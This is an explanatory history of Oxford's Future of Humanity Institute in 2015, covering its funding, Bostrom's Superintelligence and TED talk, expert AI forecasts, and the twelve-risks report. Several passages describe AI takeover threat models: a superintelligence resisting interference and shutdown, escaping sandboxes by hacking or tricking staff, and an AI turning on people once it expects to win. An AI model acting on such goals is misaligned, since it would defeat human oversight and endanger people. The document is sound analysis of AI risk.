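# The Future of Humanity Institute in 2015: publicity, grants and growth

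## What was the Future of Humanity Institute at the start of 2015?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. Its central subject was existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. The definition therefore includes a future in which people survive but can never recover, such as under a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. In the University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, Bostrom calls this the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential of intelligent life from Earth.

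At the start of 2015 FHI had about a dozen staff, a bestselling book by its director, and large grants that were all due to run out by April 2016.

### Founding and place in the university

FHI's first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future. According to the journalist Tom Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part went to FHI. The story inside FHI was that Bostrom won Martin over at a donors' dinner, though Bostrom remembers no single turning point. The grant was enough to pay a few people for three years.

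On its first web page, the Future of Humanity Institute announced that it would become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". It listed four programmes. Two were on human enhancement, the use of medicine and technology to raise people's abilities, moods or lifespans above normal. Another was on global catastrophes, and the last was on future technologies in general. The page mentioned artificial intelligence once, as an example alongside molecular manufacturing.

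FHI answered to two bodies with different priorities. Martin's gift had created what is now the Oxford Martin School, which funds research across the university's departments. FHI's job within the School was to look out for distant, overarching problems while other institutes worked on more specific ones, and the School's director wanted work that could change policy. But FHI was organisationally part of the Faculty of Philosophy. Niel Bowerman, who became FHI's assistant director in 2015, later told Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that the Faculty valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

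Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist by training who joined FHI in January 2006 and stayed until it closed, wrote its fullest history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg warns that the history is neither unbiased nor complete, and its complaints about university administrators clearly give only one side of a dispute. It is still the best record of FHI's early size and finances.

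By Sandberg's count, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director in its first years. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books, though Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have served to satisfy grants. The first big project, ENHANCE, ran from 2006 to 2008 on European Union money and examined the ethics of enhancement, with the Oxford team taking the part on cognition. Sandberg says the team delivered what the funder required and used the protection this gave them to pursue the questions they really cared about.

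### Who paid, and for what

Sandberg gives these sums for the period before the large grants of 2015 and after:

| Funder | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, founding grant and extensions | £1.3m | 2006–2012 |
| Oxford Martin School, Future of Technology programme | £1.2m | 2012–2014 |
| Amlin, an insurer | £0.9m | 2013–2016 |
| Private donors | about £760,000 | before 2016 |

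One private donor also added £225,000 to the technology programme. The four sums in the table come to a little over £4 million, or roughly £400,000 a year over a decade. Sandberg puts the shares for 2005 to 2016 at 60 per cent from the Martin School and 20 per cent each from Amlin and private donors. Those shares total 100 per cent but omit the European money behind ENHANCE and a Leverhulme Trust grant for work on population ethics, which FHI had won by early 2014. So the list can't be complete, though nothing suggests that the individual figures are wrong, and the university gives the same sum for Amlin.

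The Oxford Martin School's pages give different dates for the end of its direct funding of FHI. *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012, while *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2015. The later date probably includes the School's funding of the technology programme, which was formally separate from FHI but shared its office and its director, Bostrom.

Almost all of this money was for a specific purpose and a limited time. The Amlin collaboration shows most clearly how that affected the research. Insurers use complicated computer models to estimate their exposure to disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes, and much of the industry relies on the same few models. An error in one of them could therefore mislead many companies in the same way at once, and Amlin wanted to know whether this could cause a collapse like that of 2007–8. The question was a good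 one but not closely related to human extinction, and Sandberg admits that it "was not a natural fit". FHI later handed the work on to another institute. In an earlier comment that Sandberg reprints, Bostrom had defended taking on this kind of project, saying that without enough unrestricted donations, FHI had to "chase academic funding pots" and do some less relevant work in return.

*A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) gives the best picture of how funding affected individual researchers. Nick Beckstead was a research fellow at FHI and Ó hÉigeartaigh was its manager. Only two people, Bostrom and Daniel Dewey, could spend nearly all their time on what they thought most important. The investor Alexander Tamas funded Dewey privately. The rest could largely follow their own judgment but worked under "fairly substantial constraints" from institutional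 funders.

Short grants also left gaps in funding for salaries. In November 2012, FHI was paying two established researchers, Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, from its unassigned funds until new grants came through, as Maxwell (2012) reported in *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Around the same time, FHI advertised a post and found four applicants it wanted, but could afford only one. By April 2014 it had about £100,000 in reserve. A researcher cost around £77,000 a year, including travel, events and support staff, so the reserve would have paid for one for about fifteen months.

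These statements come from fundraisers, who have a reason to stress how little money they have. Dewey himself wrote such an appeal in September 2014, *The Future of Humanity Institute could make use of your money*, to correct the impression that a group inside an ancient university must be financially secure. But the grant end dates in Beckstead's notes are facts, and they support Dewey's account.

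### From human enhancement to AI

Around 2010 FHI began to wind down its work on enhancement. Sandberg writes that the topic still drew academic and public interest, but that its likely impact over the coming years looked minor compared with that of global catastrophes and AI. AI had worried FHI's members for a long time, but it had not been a core part of their academic research. It was one of several topics at their 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of the dangers of advanced AI, spoke.

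The change owed much to a book that Bostrom began writing in 2009. It was about existential risks in general, with a chapter on AI, but that chapter grew until it displaced the rest. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, and gave the participants an early manuscript of the book. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new, spoke there. In December 2012 Oxford hosted an established conference on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks), and FHI followed it with its own meeting on the impacts and risks of such systems.

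FHI's hiring also shifted toward AI. Armstrong arrived in September 2011, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, and Dewey in 2012. They were FHI's first technical AI safety researchers, who worked on how to design an AI that does no harm rather than on the ethics or politics of having one. In September 2013 FHI hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, gave the keynote. FHI had therefore completed its turn to AI before the 2015 money arrived, and much of the funding for that turn had come from the Martin School, which was interested in long-range technological change in general.

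### *Superintelligence* and its argument

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had grown out of a chapter, in the summer of 2014. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify. Bostrom considered several ways to create one, including genetically enhancing people and emulating whole human brains on computers, and judged AI the most plausible.

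He took seriously the possibility that it could arrive abruptly, through an intelligence explosion: a hypothetical process in which an AI improves itself, and each improvement speeds the next. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, sets out the ratio that Bostrom used to think about its speed:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. Beyond what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so a gain in intelligence adds to the effort, which brings a further gain. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays level, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises fast enough, growth slows and there is no intelligence explosion.

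In the central argument, an AI project that passes the crossover point might pull so far ahead of its rivals that its system could impose its goals on the whole world. Great intelligence would not give that system good goals, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. An agent as clever as Einstein could, without contradiction, want only to count blades of grass. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals would still have reason to survive, keep their goals unchanged, think better and acquire resources. A superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal would therefore have a motive and the means to stop people from interfering with it, and to take the resources they live on. Choosing the goal carefully is harder than it sounds. In Armstrong's example, a machine ordered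 to keep people "safe and happy" might entomb them all in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Bostrom concludes that catastrophe is likely unless somebody first solves the control problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligent machine does what people want.

The conclusion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is more guarded than many newspaper versions of it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a premise-by-premise reconstruction, gives the thesis as the claim that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, which is itself only "a serious possibility". Bostrom thought that human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, but he did not say it was close. As Brundage points out, the case for starting research early rests on how hard the control problem is, so critics who dwelt on the limits of AI at the time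 missed the point.

The first step in the argument is probably the weakest. The economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, objected that intelligence means being good at many mental tasks by using many separate modules, so there is no one place to improve it. He could see no plausible way for a single project to outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace questioned the ratio. She looked for evidence that putting more money into a technology speeds up its progress and found surprisingly little. Her finding is a reason for doubt but not a refutation, because funding is a rough measure of effort and a machine that rewrites itself would be a very odd sort of effort. Hanson's objection is more serious, but even if he is right, it rules out only a sudden takeover by one system. The two theses about goals would still stand, and so would the worry about building powerful machines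 that pursue the wrong thing.

Brundage, then at Arizona State University, thought that the book demolished the assumption that the risks of AI could safely be left for later, but that it offered few concrete proposals for what society should do. Elon Musk and Bill Gates both recommended it. According to Ough, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and later co-founded OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. Ough also passes on a report that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit considered it important. Praise from these four did much to widen the book's readership, but it is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because none of them was an AI researcher and Parfit knew Bostrom personally.

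### Size and prospects

FHI had about a dozen staff at the start of 2015, roughly triple the number in its early years, before any of the 2015 grants arrived. This is an estimate, because no reliable figure exists for the end of 2014 or the first weeks of 2015. The nearest is Beckstead's count of twelve from April 2014: nine researchers, two project managers and one administrator. Four research associates also took an active part, and the annual budget was about £700,000. Beckstead left that November, Ó hÉigeartaigh was moving most of his time to a sister centre in Cambridge, and the Leverhulme grant was to pay for a new hire.

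The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had also attracted public attention. In its own summary of 2014, it claimed more than 20 publications and policy reports and over 1,000 media pieces about its research. An interview with Bostrom in *The Atlantic* in 2012 had been read more than half a million times, and a BBC article in April 2013 had 1.2 million readers in a day. Both readership figures come from a document Oxford wrote to promote the impact of its research, though Oxford could support the BBC figure with written testimony from the BBC's education correspondent. FHI had sought some of this attention. It had paid to fly in a journalist and was pleased with the coverage that followed.

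FHI's problem was funding. The project that covered Bostrom's salary, the conferences and the visitor programme ended in August 2015, and as of April 2014 nothing had replaced it. Dewey's fellowship ran out that summer, and the other large project ended in April 2016. Ó hÉigeartaigh had a list of what he would do with more money. About £600,000 would pay for support staff, longer contracts and some freedom from funders for the strongest researchers. With around £3 million, FHI could set up a joint programme on existential risk with Cambridge, for which the two had recently failed to win a grant. A joint Oxford–Cambridge centre received funding in July 2015, but only for work on AI.

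## How did Bostrom put his case to the public, and what did AI researchers reply?

Bostrom reached the general public in 2015 mainly through a TED talk, given in March and posted online on 27 April, and a long profile in *The New Yorker* in November. The AI researchers who objected mostly said that human-level AI was too far away to worry about, a reply that has since become much less convincing. Eleven years of AI progress have not settled the separate question of whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

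### The TED talk

Bostrom's talk lasts sixteen and a half minutes. According to the transcript, Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he began with how recently humans arrived. If Earth had formed one year ago, the human species would be ten minutes old and the industrial era two seconds old. He attributed the rapid change in that time to the human mind. Kanzi, an ape who had learned 200 symbols, and Ed Witten, a leading string theorist, have much the same kind of brain. Only 250,000 generations separate them from their last common ancestor, too few for evolution to have built much complicated new machinery. Some fairly small changes must therefore have taken humans "from broken-off tree branches to intercontinental ballistic missiles". Bostrom argued that a further change in whatever does the thinking could matter as much.

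Machine intelligence might be that change. Programmers used to write knowledge into AI systems by hand and got out only what they had put in. By 2015 they were building systems that learned from raw data, including one that could learn to play Atari games. Bostrom granted that no system yet came near the human ability to learn and plan across different fields, and he cited a survey of experts on when one might match it. He saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Transistors operate billions of times a second, compared with perhaps 200 for neurons, and a computer can fill a warehouse, whereas a brain has to fit inside a skull.

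Bostrom said that most people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and the physicist Edward Witten at the other. He drew a longer line that starts at zero and runs through the mouse and the chimpanzee, with the village idiot and Witten almost side by side. He said AI might need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse and many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and then pass through the whole human range in moments and keep going.

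This step needs more defence than Bostrom gave it. The similarity of human brains shows that evolution needed only small changes to get from one to another, but engineers might still find those changes hard to copy. Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning, described the uncertainty well to the journalist Raffi Khatchadourian (*The Doomsday Invention*, 2015). Mitchell thought that human-level AI is very far off if the brain is a million separate tricks that evolution piled up, but that it could be much closer if the brain rests on a couple of dozen general mechanisms. He no longer felt that there were gaping holes.

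The rest of the talk was about power and goals. A chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends more on people than on themselves. Humanity's fate might depend in the same way on a superintelligence's goals. Bostrom warned against imagining a superintelligence as a person. He also restated the orthogonality thesis, without naming it, by saying that intelligence steers the future towards certain outcomes, which need not be good. A weak AI with the goal of making people smile might do something amusing, but a superintelligent one could get better results by taking over the world and using electrodes to fix every face in a permanent grin. Bostrom called such cases "cartoon examples". He argued that anyone who builds a powerful system to pursue an objective should make sure the objective includes everything they care about, unlike King Midas, who forgot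 about his food and his daughter when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold.

Bostrom thought people shouldn't rely on being able to switch off a superintelligent AI. They might by then depend on it, as they already depend on the Internet, which has no obvious off switch. An intelligent adversary can also foresee threats and plan around them, which he gave as the reason Neanderthals never stopped humans. Nor did he expect people to be able to confine the AI to a sealed software environment forever. Human hackers already find bugs in secure systems and trick employees into handing over their account details, and a superintelligence should be better at both.

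Bostrom wanted an AI that would be safe even after it escaped, because it shared human values. Since nobody could write all those values out in a programming language, the AI would use its own intelligence to learn them, and its builders would design it to pursue them or to do what it predicted people would approve of. Bostrom was "fairly optimistic" that this could work. But the AI's values would have to match ours in every new situation, including those where nobody could check its behaviour beforehand. Making a superintelligence safe would therefore take more work than just building one, and somebody might build one before anyone had done that work. He urged researchers to solve as much of the control problem as they could in advance, though he conceded some parts might have to wait until they knew how the system was built.

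Even sympathetic organisations took different things from the talk. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) called Bostrom's outlook "relatively positive", while the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston-based non-profit, was less reassured. In FLI's notice, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Haas (2015) also wrote, incorrectly, that Bostrom expected superintelligence by 2040 or 2050. Those were the dates surveyed experts gave for human-level AI, and Bostrom had added that "nobody really knows".

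### The survey and its successors

Bostrom ran the survey with Vincent Müller, a philosopher at FHI. They questioned four groups between November 2012 and May 2013 (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). They asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and told respondents to assume that science continued without major disruption. Respondents also estimated how likely superintelligence was to follow within thirty years, and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be.

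| Group | Answered | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Superintelligence within 30 years | Outcome bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% |
| Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% |
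| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% |

The last column gives averages and the other estimates are medians. For a 10 per cent chance, the overall median was 2022.

Bostrom was generous in his TED talk when he called the respondents "some of the world's leading A.I. experts". *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only the 29 most-cited authors clearly fitted that description, and that the largest group, 72 people, came from conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford. Many of those 72 were committed to the goal that the survey asked about. Leaving them out would change the dates surprisingly little, since the most-cited authors gave even odds by 2050 and their 90 per cent date was earlier than the overall one. It would change the estimate of danger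 far more, since the most-cited authors gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8 per cent, against 24 per cent from the Oxford group.

Seven in ten of those invited never answered, and sceptics may have been especially likely to ignore the email. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a veteran critic of AI, refused to take part, calling even the writing of such a questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the people who had not replied and got three more responses. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers can't show much. The medians also leave out anyone who ticked "never", as 28 people did for the 90 per cent date. The survey is good enough for Müller and Bostrom's stated aim, which was to "gauge the perception" of experts rather than to produce well-founded predictions.

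Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, doubted the result and sent his own question to 193 Fellows of the field's main professional association in March 2016. His wording makes the surveys hard to compare, but according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, the answers look similar if his question is read as asking for the 90 per cent date.

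Later surveys show how much forecasts depend on the question. Katja Grace, whose doubts about Bostrom's ratio came up earlier, ran a large one with colleagues in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that their respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. Yet they did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but 69 years is a very long time for them to ignore machines that can do the work, so the wording probably explains much of the gap.

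The latest comparable survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), polled a panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. Allowing for the chance that it never happens, the experts' even-odds date would be somewhat later, probably in the 2050s. These dates are similar to those given in 2013, but the bar is now much higher. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

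The same panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the poll closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one of Anthropic's models.

### The profile in *The New Yorker*

Khatchadourian visited FHI earlier in 2015 and found an office that was "part physics lab, part college dorm room". Its two conference rooms were named after Arkhipov and Petrov, Soviet officers who had each helped prevent a nuclear war. He felt that the work there was motivated by the idea that a few technically minded people, working in obscurity and against the consensus, might save the world.

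Bostrom hesitated to let Khatchadourian watch a discussion. Khatchadourian couldn't tell whether Bostrom feared the disturbance or that unguarded talk, of engineered pathogens for instance, might inspire a criminal. Khatchadourian eventually watched half a dozen staff discuss whether a disaster such as a continent-wide famine could start a chain of political events that ended in human extinction. If it could, perhaps they should take a merely catastrophic risk as seriously as an existential one. Bostrom worked through the problem on a whiteboard with obvious pleasure.

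Khatchadourian's verdict on *Superintelligence* was mixed. He did not think it deeply original, but he credited Bostrom with bringing the discipline of analytic philosophy to a "messy corpus of ideas" from the edges of academic life. He found the book often lucid but given to "moments of messianic urgency", and he complained that Bostrom often gave machines almost divine abilities. He thought some passages too speculative to take seriously, and quoted one about an AI with an IQ of 6,455. That was a poor choice, because Bostrom's point there was that we could infer nothing from such a number about what the machine could do. Khatchadourian also noted the book's modesty, including Bostrom's admission that many of its points were "probably wrong".

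The profile also contrasts two meetings. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who became president of the AI researchers' professional association in 2007, convened the earlier one at Asilomar in California. Most participants doubted the idea of an intelligence explosion, thought near-term problems deserved more attention, and worried about raising a false alarm. Bart Selman, who helped to organise the panel on long-term questions, summed up the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". David McAllester, who led that panel, was less comfortable, because he thought it was hubris to be 99 per cent certain of safety for fifty years.

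In January 2015 FLI held a closed meeting in Puerto Rico. It ended with an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, that called for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Khatchadourian attributes the change to deep learning, the training of large neural networks on huge amounts of data, which had taken off since Asilomar. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT had predicted that machines would not be able to describe the content of an image for at least another twenty years. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that it only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw.

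Deep learning surely contributed to the change of mood, but so did the difference in hosts. A professional association convened the Asilomar meeting, whereas FLI, the other host, existed to reduce such risks and had Bostrom on its science advisory board, as Conn (2015) mentions in *From The New Yorker*. Because the two groups were chosen differently, the change of mood between them is weaker evidence than a change within one group would be.

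Bostrom also received other public attention that autumn. He had spoken at the United Nations in October, and soon after the profile appeared, *Foreign Policy* put him on its annual list of Global Thinkers. "There is so much work that needs to be done", he said in a notice from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015).

### Was it too early to worry?

Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early" because AI was "eons away". Etzioni had called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex", but he agreed that the field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions. He had written a short paper on them decades before and decided that the problem was too remote to think about productively. He said that nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years,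 and that anyone who thought progress was faster should show him the evidence.

Stuart Russell, one of Bostrom's main supporters among AI researchers, answered with a story about physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows how quickly an expert's confident dismissal can prove wrong, but not that any particular breakthrough is close. AI also has a history of failed promises. The scientists who founded the field in 1955 hoped for a significant advance from one summer's work. Russell's better argument was that companies were now spending billions of dollars to get the missing breakthroughs.

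As Brundage had pointed out, Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. In *A Difficult Topic* (Bostrom 2015), a short statement for the website Edge, he called machines "very bad at thinking" outside narrow domains. He said there was so little information about when superintelligence would arrive that people should spread their expectations over a wide range of dates. He still wanted work on the control problem to start at once, partly to make progress and partly so that talented people would already be in the field when the task became clearer. Etzioni's figure of five to ten years does not answer this argument.

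The sceptics have lost the argument about timing. In 2025, the most optimistic quarter of experts on one panel gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, by 2040. The least optimistic quarter gave it 30 per cent (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, which its AI agents had found, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Other forecasts have often been too slow as well. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Those who had been too optimistic were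 mostly the heads of AI companies, and not by much. This record is a good reason to distrust the panel's date of 2050.

At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI will probably surpass human AI researchers during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, meaning that a company would rather rely on AIs alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They wrote in haste and warn of possible modelling errors. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up due to AI itself. METR's range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. In 2015, Khatchadourian wrote that no programmer had ever created code that substantially improves itself. If METR is roughly right, the feedback in Bostrom's theory has now begun, though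 human researchers still take part and nobody yet knows whether it will run away.

### Is the danger real?

Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher and writer on technology, made an objection that did not depend on when advanced AI might arrive. He told Khatchadourian that the debate was "really about religion", with people turning to metaphysics and an end-of-days story to cope with being human. This is partly true of where the ideas came from. Bostrom had been active in transhumanism, the movement to transcend human limits through technology, and described its spirit as "gung-ho techno-cheerleading". But Lanier was explaining why somebody might want to believe in the danger. The argument about goals could be sound whatever its supporters' motives, and Lanier did not say which step was wrong.

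Russell made the same complaint about the critics in general. Bostrom and others had listed problems that would arise if anyone built a superintelligence, and as far as he knew, "no one has proved why those are not real". His argument put the burden of proof on the critics, just as Etzioni's demand for evidence put it on Bostrom. Neither side could meet the other's standard because there was no superintelligence to examine.

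Bostrom began a talk to AI researchers at the Royal Society in London by assuring them that he was no Luddite. He said it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. An audience member objected that people can't control even simple computer worms, so they might not be able to contain an advanced AI and would have to work with it or for it. Bostrom replied that people tended to think either that the problem was hopeless or that it would solve itself, and that both views implied no effort was needed now. This was a fair answer to those two views, but it didn't address researchers who wanted to work on other problems, such as privacy, unemployment or weapons. Bostrom told Khatchadourian he feared that those concerns would crowd out the longer-term ones, but he also saw some use in building ties with the people who raised them.

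The views of that day's keynote speaker, Geoffrey Hinton, show why timing and danger are separate questions. Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who then worked at Google, agreed with the sceptics on timing and expected AI "no sooner than 2070", but he was more pessimistic than Bostrom about controlling it. He counted himself among those who thought control was hopeless, expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, and said that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. Asked why he did the research anyway, he said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

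Progress since then has made the question urgent but has not answered it. A system that can prove a famous theorem will not necessarily seek power, and good behaviour from today's systems would not show how a much more capable one would act in untested situations. But many people who work in AI are now worried. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. These people know the technology well, so one can no longer say, as Khatchadourian did in 2015, that the people who see no problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence".

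Surveys of the wider profession are harder to interpret. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a poll in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. But *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Responsible AI UK) reports that a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and concluded that for most of them it was not an existential threat. The two results are compatible, because a researcher who worries most about surveillance may also think extinction quite possible.

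## How did the institute propose to measure catastrophic risks and decide what to do about them?

FHI took part in two projects on catastrophic risks in 2015, and both went well beyond AI. One was a report that gave probabilities for global risks and called their worst outcomes infinite, a label that makes no sense in calculations. The other was an EU-funded project to find a better alternative to the precautionary principle, the family of rules that call for caution about a possible serious harm before the science is settled. It produced some useful papers but, according to the EU's record, no replacement.

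### The twelve risks

The Global Challenges Foundation, a Stockholm organisation that campaigns for better global governance, published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* in February 2015, a month before Bostrom's TED talk. The main authors were Dennis Pamlin, who managed the foundation's work on global risks, and Stuart Armstrong of FHI. Bostrom had made the collaboration possible. Armstrong wrote the chapter describing the risks and Pamlin wrote the rest, so the central definition and the probabilities came mainly from the foundation.

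Seth Baum, who ran a separate institute on global catastrophic risk, led the search for candidate risks. From 178 publications, the team picked out 40 that surveyed several dangers, obtained 22 of them, and counted how many mentioned each of 34 dangers. Climate change appeared in 21, nuclear war in 18 and AI in 11. The team then checked the priorities of 19 organisations and held two workshops in January 2014, one at FHI and one with financial experts in London. The workshops added global system collapse, a worldwide economic and political breakdown, although there was little research on whether it could do enough damage to qualify.

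Pamlin sorted the risks into four groups. Current risks come from what people already do. Exogenic risks, such as asteroids, begin outside human control, though people can limit the damage. Emerging risks come mostly from new technologies that could also do a lot of good. The fourth group, global policy risk, contains only bad government on a world scale, which includes both a failure to solve major problems and a worldwide totalitarian state.

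He left a danger out for any of three reasons:

- Its impact was too limited, as with tsunamis and chemical pollution.
- Nobody could do anything useful about it, as with a nearby gamma-ray burst.
- Another item already covered it, as with population growth, which adds to climate change and ecological damage.

### The definition and the estimates

Pamlin defined an infinite impact as the end of all human life, or a collapse of civilisation into "a state of great suffering" with no recovery. This definition is close to Bostrom's concept of existential risk, but Pamlin wanted a practical list and included only risks that people could influence.

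Pamlin also defined a lower level, the infinite threshold, for disasters that could set off a chain of events ending in an infinite impact. Experts suggested the fairly quick death of two billion people as a provisional figure. Elsewhere he loosened this to two billion people "negatively affected", a much weaker test. He noted that about two billion people were already living in poverty.

| Group | Risk | Reaches the threshold | Infinite impact |
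|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% |
| Current | Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |
| Current | Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | no estimate |
| Current | Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Current | Global system collapse | no estimate | no estimate |
| Exogenic | Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% |
| Exogenic | Super-volcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% |
| Emerging | Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
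| Emerging | Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Emerging | Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Emerging | Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% |
| Global policy | Future bad global governance | no estimate | no estimate |

All the estimates cover the next 100 years except those for climate change, which cover 200 because its effects take so long to appear.

The figures differ greatly in quality. Astronomers can count asteroids and craters, so the estimate for asteroid impacts rests on real data. For AI, Pamlin cited only a blog post, including its comments, and an informal survey that FHI ran in 2008. That survey was also his only source for unknown consequences and one of several for synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Its respondents gave a median chance of 2 per cent that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and 5 per cent for nanotechnology weapons. Pamlin's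 figure of 0.01 per cent for each is hundreds of times lower, and he didn't explain the difference. His endnote for super-volcanoes refers to sources but lists none. He warned that some of the numbers needed "a large grain of salt" and hoped that publishing them would provoke people into producing better ones.

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the chance that a disaster that reaches the threshold becomes an infinite impact. This is 1 in 50,000 for a pandemic, 1 in 1,000 for a nuclear war, and about 1 in 77 for an asteroid. Pamlin explained the pandemic figure by saying that disease leaves infrastructure and most of the ecosystem intact. That is reasonable, but "threshold" is then a misleading word, because on his numbers humanity almost always avoids an infinite impact after crossing it.

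### What the authors wrote about AI

AI is the exception, with the same range in both columns. In his chapter, Armstrong explains this by arguing that an AI would turn on people only if it expected to win, and that one able to bring down civilisation could also kill the survivors. He therefore thought extinction more likely than a lesser disaster. The rest of his case, including the intelligence explosion, follows *Superintelligence*.

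Armstrong also considered a milder future in which extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Many AIs of different abilities would then coexist, and the main dangers would be mass unemployment and AI-enabled warfare. A safe superintelligence, however, could help with most of the other eleven risks. He also described a model, published by FHI, of teams racing to build the first AI. Each team can go faster by cutting safety precautions. The outcome is safer when there are fewer teams, when they are less hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they do not know how much progress anyone has made.

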